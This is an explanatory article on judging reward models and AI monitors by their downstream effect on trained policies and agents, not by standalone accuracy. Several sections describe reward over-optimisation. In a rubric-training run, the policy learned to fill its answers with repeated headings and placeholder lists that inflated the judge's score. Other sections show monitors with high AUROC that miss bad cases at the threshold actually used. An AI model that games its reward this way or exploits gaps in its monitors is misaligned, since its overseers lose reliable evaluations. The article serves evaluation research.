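# Judging reward models and monitors by downstream effect rather than standalone accuracy

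## How reward models and monitors are scored, and what their effect is

A reward model is a program, usually a modified language model, that assigns a number to each output of another AI system. Developers use it in place of human judgment when they train that system or choose among its answers. A monitor is a classifier that scores a system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations for signs of trouble. Developers mostly test both in isolation, using a standalone metric: how many examples the component gets right on a fixed set with known answers. A good result doesn't guarantee that training with the reward model will produce a good system, or that the monitor's alarms will lead to good outcomes in use, which are the purposes of these components.

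*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes an accurate monitor that made an AI agent (a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools) less successful. The researchers trained a small model to predict partway through a task whether the agent would fail. On tasks held back from training, it reached an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a random example from a failing run scored above a random example from a successful one 94% of the time. The researchers then acted on its warnings by either undoing the agent's last step or adding a message that failure looked likely. On questions that require facts from several documents, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without these interventions and 35% to 38% of the time with them. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost at most four percentage points.

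### From preference pairs to a reward

People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one. So annotators look at a prompt x with two outputs, A and B, and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links these marks to hidden scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x,A)) / [exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))] = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

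Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To fit a reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the parameters to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)). With a gap of 3, this loss is 0.05 for a pair in the right order and 3.05 for a pair in the wrong order.

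The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference pairs therefore cannot determine the absolute level of a reward. Adding 10 to every score on one prompt leaves the formula's result unchanged, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on another.

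The simplest use of a trained reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs from the policy (the AI model being trained or used to produce outputs), scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights.

Policy-gradient training does change them. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Then the cycle repeats with the altered policy. PPO, RLOO and GRPO are versions of this procedure. They commonly maximise

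average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the current policy, π₀ the policy at the start, and KL the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the outputs of π. An output that the policy now produces ten times as often as before costs 2.3β. The penalty has a purpose that bears directly on the worth of accuracy scores: according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it stops the policy from drifting away from the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the outputs varied.

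Rafailov and colleagues also removed the need for a separate reward model. The optimal policy under the penalised objective has π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving for r shows that every policy implies a reward, β · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this implied reward into the loss above and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, with no sampling during training. Developers can still use a reward model to label fresh pairs for methods of this family.

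### Pairwise accuracy

The usual standalone metric for a reward model is pairwise accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Nobody has access to the true reward, so benchmarks use human or AI labels instead, and experiments often use the score from a strong reward model, called the gold reward.

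Here are four outputs to one prompt, with gold rewards and the scores of three invented reward models.

| Output | Gold reward | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.503 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.502 |
| C | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.500 |
| D | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.501 |

Four outputs make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Models P and R get only CD wrong, and Model Q gets only AB wrong, so all three have an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%. But in best-of-4, P and R return output A, worth 9, while Q returns B, worth 5. R's scores are so close together that, on this scale, they would give policy-gradient training a very weak signal.

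Some benchmarks score reward models in a way that is closer to how they are used. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) usually gives the reward model one right answer and three wrong ones, and gives credit only if the right one scores highest. Guessing then earns 25%, instead of the 50% it would earn with two answers. With A as the right answer, P and R would pass and Q would fail.

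### Thresholds and AUROC

A monitor also returns a score, but someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. If three bad cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good cases score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, an alarm at 0.6 or above catches two of the three bad cases, a true positive rate (TPR) of 67%. It also flags one of the four good cases, a false positive rate (FPR) of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches every bad case but flags half the good ones. Avoiding false alarms entirely requires a threshold above 0.7, which catches only one of the three bad cases.

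The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR for all possible thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. An easier way to get the same number is to compare every bad case with every good one, counting one point when the bad case scores higher and half a point for a tie. The 3 bad cases and 4 good cases here make 12 pairs. The bad case at 0.9 scores higher than all four good cases, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than three. The one at 0.4 scores higher than two and ties with one. The total is 9.5 points out of 12, or an AUROC of 0.79. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

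AUROC is a kind of pairwise accuracy in which each pair contains one bad case and one good case. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* notes that it is also the mean TPR over all possible FPRs. It therefore doesn't describe performance at any particular threshold. It also doesn't depend on how common bad cases are, although the usefulness of an alarm does. If one case in a thousand is bad, a monitor with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% produces about 55 false alarms for each real one.

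### Three effects downstream

The downstream effect of a reward model or monitor is the change that using it causes. In best-of-N, this is the quality of the selected output, which researchers measure by its gold reward or correctness. Mistakes in ranking the other outputs do no harm there. In training, the effect is the behaviour of the resulting policy, after many rounds in which the reward model scored outputs that did not exist when its developers tested it. For a monitor in use, the effect is how many tasks succeed, or how much harm occurs, once alarms lead to a block, a retry, a warning or a human review, compared with the same system without the monitor.

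Developers still have good reasons to settle for the standalone metric. Measuring the trained policy takes a training run for each reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that developers can't tell from a bad policy whether the reward model or the training procedure was at fault. A fixed test set takes much less compute and tests the reward model alone, but it can mispredict the downstream effect for four general reasons.

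### Why a fixed test set can mislead

**Benchmarks test reward models on different cases from those they score in use.** Razin and colleagues stress that in policy-gradient training, the reward model scores only the current policy's own outputs (on-policy outputs) on the training prompts. Benchmarks use different prompts, with outputs from other systems.

A monitor can have a high AUROC even if it can't tell which runs of a given task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore the individual runs and assign each one its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 of them correctly,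 each pairing a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one. It ranks one pair incorrectly and ties on the 18 pairs whose runs come from the same task. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90. But an operator deciding whether to stop the current run cares only about those 18 pairs, where the predictor does no better than chance.

The example is not unusual. In the public collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared runs from different tasks or different agents. Within a single task, monitors that saw only the early part of a run scored 0.50 to 0.55, while stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of around 0.84 to 0.93.

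Choosing outputs by a reward model's score also selects for errors that inflate the score. Suppose the score is the gold reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If it picks the best of 16 outputs, the winner's score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations of the gold reward above the mean, but half of that lead is error. The gold reward therefore improves by about 1.25 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model.

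Harder selection still improves the output in that milder case. It can do harm when the reward model's errors on a few outputs are larger than any real difference in quality. For example, if one output in a thousand is worthless but gets the top score, and the reward model ranks everything else perfectly, its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8%. Best-of-16 sampling selects a worthless output 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Policy-gradient training raises the probability of outputs that scored well, so it can make the worthless output the usual one. The reward model has the same accuracy on the same test set in all three cases, which differ only in how strongly they optimize for its score.

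In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a fixed reward model to supply the gold reward. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later declined. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The formula fitted their experiments closely (R² of 97% to 99%). It implies that a developer should let K grow only as fast as log M, which grows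 slowly. Ignoring constants, doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises the largest possible gain by about 3%.

**A ranking does not reflect the size of the scores or the choice of threshold.** Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten changes neither its accuracy nor its choice in best-of-N. In training with a fixed β, however, it has the same effect as cutting the KL penalty to a tenth. The spread of the scores over the current policy's outputs, which Razin and colleagues call reward variance, also affects how fast the policy learns.

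A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss bad cases at the threshold where it is used. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 that caught none of 38 bad cases at the threshold chosen to keep false alarms near 5%. The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per task. If each step of a harmless task has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 40% chance of at least one. Medicine has dealt with the limits of AUROC for longer. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUROC together with a calibration plot (whether cases with a predicted risk of 20% go wrong 20% of the time) and a measure of whether decisions improve.

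An alarm has an effect only when someone or something acts on it, and that action can do harm even when the alarm is right. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) proved that this can happen with no visible loss of accuracy. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients at the end of life. It predicts survival from tumour growth rate and reserves treatment for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, which makes the predictions look more accurate than before.

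So measuring AUROC again after deployment does not show whether the model helped either. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed, AUROC can rise after a harmful deployment and fall after a beneficial one. For example, if an AI monitor's warnings prevent failures, many of the runs it flagged end well and count as false alarms, which can lower its AUROC.

### How to read a correlation

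None of these reasons shows that standalone metrics fail in general. The usual test is to measure the accuracy and downstream effect of several reward models and compute the correlation between the two.

Pearson's coefficient takes each model's distance from the average on both measures, in standard deviations, and averages the products. It is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no linear trend, and −1 when they lie on a falling line. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order counts. The two can differ a great deal. For example, five reward models might have accuracies of 60, 76, 77, 78 and 79%, and the policies trained with them might score 40, 58, 57, 59 and 56. Pearson's coefficient is then 0.97 and Spearman's is 0.30. Without the weakest model, both are −0.40. The 0.97 comes from the gap between one bad reward model and four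 decent ones, so it is little help to a developer choosing among the four.

The number of models matters just as much. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval for a Pearson correlation of 0.5 is −0.19 to 0.86 with ten models, 0.03 to 0.79 with 17, and 0.35 to 0.63 with 113. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N, where their correlation of 0.87 has an interval of about 0.82 to 0.91. They tested only 17 in PPO, where every reward model needs its own training runs.

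Even these intervals are too narrow when the reward models share a base model or training data, as they often do, because the approximation treats each model as an independent draw. Wen and colleagues got 90 comparisons from ten reward models by using each in turn as the ground truth for the other nine. Those 90 comparisons contain much less information than 90 separately built reward models would provide.

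## Reward models with known errors and the models trained on them

When the true reward is unknown, it is usually impossible to say how wrong a reward model is. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by introducing known errors. They trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a different share of the pairs for each model. Each larger set of swaps included the smaller ones, so if one model had 10% of its labels flipped and another had 25%, their training data disagreed on 15% of the pairs. Each model then served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies.

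The policy and all ten reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The researchers optimised the policy using either best-of-1,280 or PPO with no KL penalty. The prompts came from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench's answer pairs that the proxy and the gold model ranked the same way.

### Regret and the normalised drop ratio

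Regret is the reward that a policy misses out on because it learned from a proxy. Let J(π) be the average gold reward of policy π, and let J_max and J_min be the highest and lowest averages that any policy can reach at the same KL divergence from the starting point. Then

regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min).

If the best such policy averages 5, the worst −3 and the trained one 4, regret is 1/8. Nobody can search all possible policies, however, so Wen and colleagues used a substitute that they call the normalised drop ratio:

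NDR = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π* is a policy optimised for the gold reward with the same settings. Suppose the starting policy averages 1, the policy trained on the gold reward reaches 5, and the one trained on the proxy reaches 4. The ratio is 3/4, because training on the proxy achieved three quarters of the available gain. Despite the name, a higher ratio means a better policy. The ratio is negative if training on the proxy made the policy worse. So when Wen and colleagues write that accuracy correlates positively with regret, they mean that more accurate reward models produced better policies.

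| Accuracy against NDR | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.66 means that accuracy and the ratio gave the same order for about 83% of pairs, and 0.47 means 73%. For the mean reciprocal rank, the researchers took the most accurate proxy for each gold model, ranked its policy among the nine, and averaged 1/rank. This average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy, 0.5 if it always gave the second best, and about 0.31 on average for a proxy picked at random.

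Wen and colleagues call this a weak positive correlation, which seems to understate it for the whole set of ten. Coefficients of 0.6 to 0.75 are moderate to strong by common rules of thumb, and choosing the most accurate reward model worked much better than choosing at random.

But the design favors accuracy, because flipping labels in growing amounts makes some reward models plainly worse than others, while a developer usually chooses among candidates that are all decent. In a variant closer to that situation, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on growing portions of the same data. The correlation was much lower than for reward models that differed in size, which they suggest may be because the accuracies were so close together. Even among the models with flipped labels, similar accuracies led to quite different ratios. These results support calling accuracy a weak guide for choosing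 between similar reward models.

The PPO figures are also too uncertain to justify two decimal places. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report a Spearman coefficient of 0.48 for the same reward models, also without a KL penalty, and they don't explain why it differs from 0.61. Adding a penalty of 0.05 raised the coefficient from 0.48 to 0.67, so accuracy better predicted the overall order of the policies. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40, which means accuracy became worse at identifying the best policy.

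### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues tested reward models on answers from Llama-3-8B, the starting policy, because a reward model will score the policy's own outputs. The Spearman coefficients were 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO, compared with 0.75 and 0.61 for RewardBench's original answers, which come from many models. Using the policy's answers therefore lowered the coefficient for best-of-N, and the small gain for PPO was within the variation between random test sets. However, the test didn't cover the outputs PPO moves on to during training, where a reward model is most likely to make errors.

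The quality of the answers mattered more than their origin. The researchers sorted many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy predicted the outcome best on pairs of one middling and one poor answer. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of one good and one middling answer predicted it best. They attribute this to PPO pushing the policy harder, so that its answers end up near the top of the ranking and the reward model has to rank answers correctly there. This makes sense for PPO but leaves the best-of-N result puzzling, since best-of-1,280 also returns only the answer the proxy ranks highest.

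Changing the prompts could also weaken the correlation. In best-of-N, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths prompts, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. In PPO, however, accuracy on maths prompts was the worst predictor of results on maths prompts, with a correlation of 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO, which updates one set of weights for all of them. When GPT-4o reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the best-of-N correlation stayed fairly stable, but the PPO correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew.

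Increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to five raised the Spearman coefficient slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. More usefully, it cut the variation between random test sets by more than half. Calibration (whether the gap between two scores matches how often the higher-scored answer is better) was a very weak predictor, with coefficients of 0.17 and 0.06.

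These gains don't account for the number of judgments needed to label the answers. Ranking five answers can take seven pairwise judgments and gives ten ordered pairs, but the same seven judgments could cover seven separate prompts. Wen and colleagues held the number of judgments fixed and simulated annotators whose errors follow a Bradley-Terry model. Extra answers per prompt still improved best-of-N results, though when the total number of judgments was small, the benefit shrank quickly as the number of answers grew. The extra answers gave no significant advantage in PPO.

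### What accuracy is worth if errors are pure noise

In an ideal case, accuracy determines the downstream effect exactly. As in the earlier best-of-16 example, the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Here, the noise can have any size. Let ρ be the correlation between the proxy score and the gold reward.

Take two random answers. Let u be the difference between their gold rewards and w the difference between their proxy scores, each divided by its standard deviation. Then

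w = ρu + √(1 − ρ²) · v,

where v is a standard normal variable independent of u. Plot (u, v) as a point on a plane. Every direction from the origin is equally likely. The gold reward favours the first answer if the point lies on the positive side of the line u = 0, and the proxy favours it if the point lies on the positive side of the line w = 0. These lines cross at an angle of arccos(ρ). The gold reward and the proxy disagree only when the point falls in one of the two opposite wedges between the lines, which together take up arccos(ρ)/π of the circle. Accuracy a is the remaining share:

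a = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π, which rearranges to ρ = sin(π(a − ½)).

When the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from N answers, its proxy score is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on N. Its gold reward is on average ρ·m standard deviations above the mean gold reward, whereas choosing by gold reward would give m. The proxy therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the attainable gain for any N, and in this ideal case ρ is the normalised drop ratio.

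| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the attainable gain kept (ρ) | Share of the rise in proxy score that is real (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 10% |
| 70% | 59% | 35% |
| 75% | 71% | 50% |
| 80% | 81% | 65% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% |

A reward model that gets a quarter of all pairs wrong still keeps 71% of the gain, because most of its mistakes are on pairs of nearly equal quality. Improving accuracy also has diminishing returns. Raising it from 60% to 70% adds 28 percentage points of gain, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 14.

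Wen and colleagues made the same assumptions and wrote accuracy as an integral, which they evaluated numerically. The formula above gives its exact value. For their downstream measure, they instead divided the policy's gold reward by its proxy reward, which gives ρ², the last column of the table. This is lower than ρ because the noise also widens the spread of the proxy scores. They call ρ² the degree of over-optimisation, although a higher value is better here too.

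Their real reward models departed from the ideal case in several ways. When they plotted measured best-of-N results against accuracy, some points lay well off the predicted curve. More tellingly, the normalised drop ratios differed depending on whether model A was judged by model B or B by A, even though accuracy and ρ are the same in both directions. No formula that uses accuracy alone could reproduce this asymmetry. PPO also produced more extreme ratios than best-of-N.

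The gold reward also sometimes fell as N grew. It hardly dropped when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, but it declined noticeably for nearly all proxies when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, even though the accuracies were similar. In the ideal case, increasing N always raises the gold reward, so these proxies must have had errors of some other kind.

### Over-optimisation since 2022

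Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already used this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Independent normal noise could not explain why their gold reward began to fall, so they mainly suspected that optimisation leads to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

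Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled the training data for proxies with 3 million to 3 billion. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold reward R followed

R = d(α − βd) in best-of-N, and R = d(α − β log d) in PPO,

where α and β depend on the reward model. In best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed it at up to 60,000.

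Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they lost less to over-optimisation. More training data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. In best-of-1,000, reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed to give similar gold rewards, whether they had reached that loss through size or data. This is some evidence in favour of standalone metrics, though Gao, Schulman and Hilton call it weak. They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence and only had the effect of stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

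Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the PPO formula fits these methods too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

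In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the gold reward levels off without falling, because their proxy score is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the available comparisons. A decline therefore indicates that a reward model scores some outputs higher than its data justify. Their experiments measured the height of the peak, which is the gold reward at the best N for each proxy. The peak kept rising with more data even when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

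The absence of a decline in gold reward is not enough to recommend a reward model, though. If the model's scores are random, the gold reward doesn't decline because it never rises. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, advise benchmark designers to treat the degree of over-optimisation as a useful tool, not as the end goal.

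Training with rubrics is a recent example. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on 1,000 other medical prompts with physician-written rubrics. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded those answers. They used Sonnet's grade as the gold score but didn't train on it because it cost 20 times as much.

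Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science prompts, the gold score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

These runs also show that a judge's accuracy depends on the policy it scores. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 88% of the medical criteria as met and Claude marked 49%. They agreed on only 56% of the criteria, and in nearly all the disagreements GPT-4o-mini was too generous. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge could not make its score fall while the other judge's score rose. A bias that grew as the style of the answers changed could have this effect, but that explanation is less likely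 because the late answers had so little content.

Their remedy was to drop a random part of each rubric at every training step, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt. With about half the criteria dropped, the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical prompts, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science prompts. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so the benefit came mainly from a smaller decline after the peak. Half a rubric is a noisier measure of an answer than the whole rubric, but training on it produced a better policy, presumably because a template that satisfies one criterion no longer earned a reward at every step. Nearly all of these results come from a single training run per setting.

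### The accuracy paradox and a worst-case theorem

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models scoring relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then ran PPO with the saved versions. For all three tasks and all three sizes of T5, the best policy came from a reward model of middling accuracy.

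The experiment doesn't establish that greater accuracy does harm. The three reward models that graded the final policies were 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, barely above the best of the reward models under test, so grading error may explain part of any difference between policies. Looking only at the single best policy also favours reward models of middling accuracy. If the ten most accurate reward models were equally good and only chance separated their policies, the most accurate one would come first one time in ten. The saved versions differ in more than accuracy, since longer training also changes the size and spread of the scores. In the relevance task, the reward model behind the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one, which fits the idea that reward variance affects learning.

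Chen and colleagues note that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture. Their results support the modest conclusion that the most accurate of several mediocre reward models may not be the best one to train with, which agrees with the findings of Wen and colleagues.

Wen and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) for the theoretical result that low error in training does not guarantee low regret. The earlier example of a worthless output with the top score shows how this can happen. If the starting policy produces that output with probability ε, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly is at most about 2ε. This share can be arbitrarily small, yet the policy that maximises the reward produces the worthless output every time.

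A limit on KL divergence offers some protection, because moving all probability onto an output with initial probability ε requires a divergence of log(1/ε). That is 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand output and 13.8 for one in a million. Under a tighter limit, a bad output must start out more common for training to make it the usual one, so an ordinary test set is more likely to contain it. The theorem means that no accuracy short of 100% is a guarantee by itself, but it concerns what can happen in the worst case, so it is compatible with the fairly high correlations that Wen and colleagues measured.

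### Two objections to downstream tests

If accuracy is an imperfect guide, developers could judge reward models by the policies they produce. A bad policy may be due to the optimiser instead of the reward model. The normalised drop ratio partly accounts for this by comparing the policy with one trained on the gold reward using the same settings, so a badly tuned optimiser holds back both. Outside such experiments, developers have no gold reward to train on, but they can still run best-of-N, which doesn't train the policy. If the selected answers are poor, the reward model is probably the cause. If they are good and PPO still makes the policy worse, the cause may be PPO's settings or the reward model's errors on outputs that only PPO reaches.

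The objection matters more to someone repairing a reward model than to someone choosing one, who needs a reward model that works with the optimiser they plan to use. Wen and colleagues' results differ between best-of-N and PPO, which suggests that a reward model's downstream quality depends on the optimiser.

The other objection is that the gold reward in these experiments is itself a model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a proxy to capture. Wen and colleagues instead used gold models that were the same size as the proxies and started from the same weights. They trained most of these gold models on data with some labels flipped.

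The effect of the gold model's errors depends on whether the proxy shares them. If the two models' errors are independent, selection by the proxy does not favour the gold model's errors, and they average out over many prompts. Shared errors are a bigger problem. If both models overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will gain on both scores, and the experiment will not detect the over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton list such correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human preferences. Yang and colleagues reduced the risk by using two judges from different companies.

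Standalone accuracy has the same weakness, because its reference labels also come from people or models that make mistakes. The objection is therefore a reason to choose the gold reward carefully and have people check some of the final outputs, but not to go back to accuracy alone.

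## Reward-model benchmarks checked against trained models

Wen and colleagues controlled the errors in their reward models. Developers more often use public benchmarks to choose among reward models that other people built and whose errors nobody has measured. Two research groups have tested whether benchmark scores predict the quality of policies trained with the reward models.

Nathan Lambert and colleagues released the first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, in 2024. It measures pairwise accuracy on 2,985 prompts, each with a good and a bad response. The prompts cover ordinary chat, harder chat with misleading answers, safety (when to refuse and when not to) and reasoning, which includes pairs of correct and buggy programs. Many of the pairs come from existing chatbot tests, and people checked their labels by hand. Lambert and colleagues said the link between these scores and training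 results still needed research.

### Nine reward models put to a vote

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied that link in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part contains 16,038 pairs of answers from 20 chatbots, each with the vote of a visitor to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The other part has 2,555 problems, mostly in maths, coding, science and general knowledge, each with 32 sampled answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

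To find out which of these scores matter, the researchers trained nine policies that differed only in the reward model. They sampled 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all the answers. For each prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with a rejected answer from a randomly drawn rank, using the same random ranks for all nine reward models. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of pairs with DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, along with three existing models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer.

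| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Correlation with human ranking of chatbots | Arena score of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
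| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1178 without the extra training. The 95% intervals extend about ten points either way, so four policies clearly improved and four showed no gain. The top policy scored 44 points above the bottom one, so it would win about 56% of votes between the two.

Frick and colleagues had chosen nine popular, recent reward models with high RewardBench scores, and among these models the scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. One possible reason is that developers had been tuning their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared RewardBench with its successor. The two benchmarks agreed less about other developers' reward models than about the team's own.

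Accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena scores best. Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank the 20 chatbots, and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. How closely the two rankings agreed had almost no correlation with the Arena scores. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the best chatbot ranking of the nine reward models but the lowest accuracy, and the policy trained with it did not improve. Errors on single pairs can cancel out when a reward model ranks chatbots over thousands of pairs. Ranking chatbots also depends on telling a strong model from a weak one, which helps little in DPO training when all the answers come from the same model. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post about the same work, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and ranking correlation to choose a judge for comparing models.

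Accuracy on human votes partly measures a preference for longer answers. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which favours longer answers, agreed with 59.8% of the votes, beating three of the nine reward models, including OffsetBias-8B, whose policy clearly improved. When voters preferred the shorter answer, the baseline agreed with them only 6% of the time. Since people also voted on the trained policies, a reward model that favoured longer answers could do well on both measures. Frick and colleagues checked this by adjusting the Arena scores for length and formatting. The adjusted scores correlated slightly less with accuracy on human votes, and equally well with accuracy on problems that a program can mark. Length therefore explains only a small part of the result.

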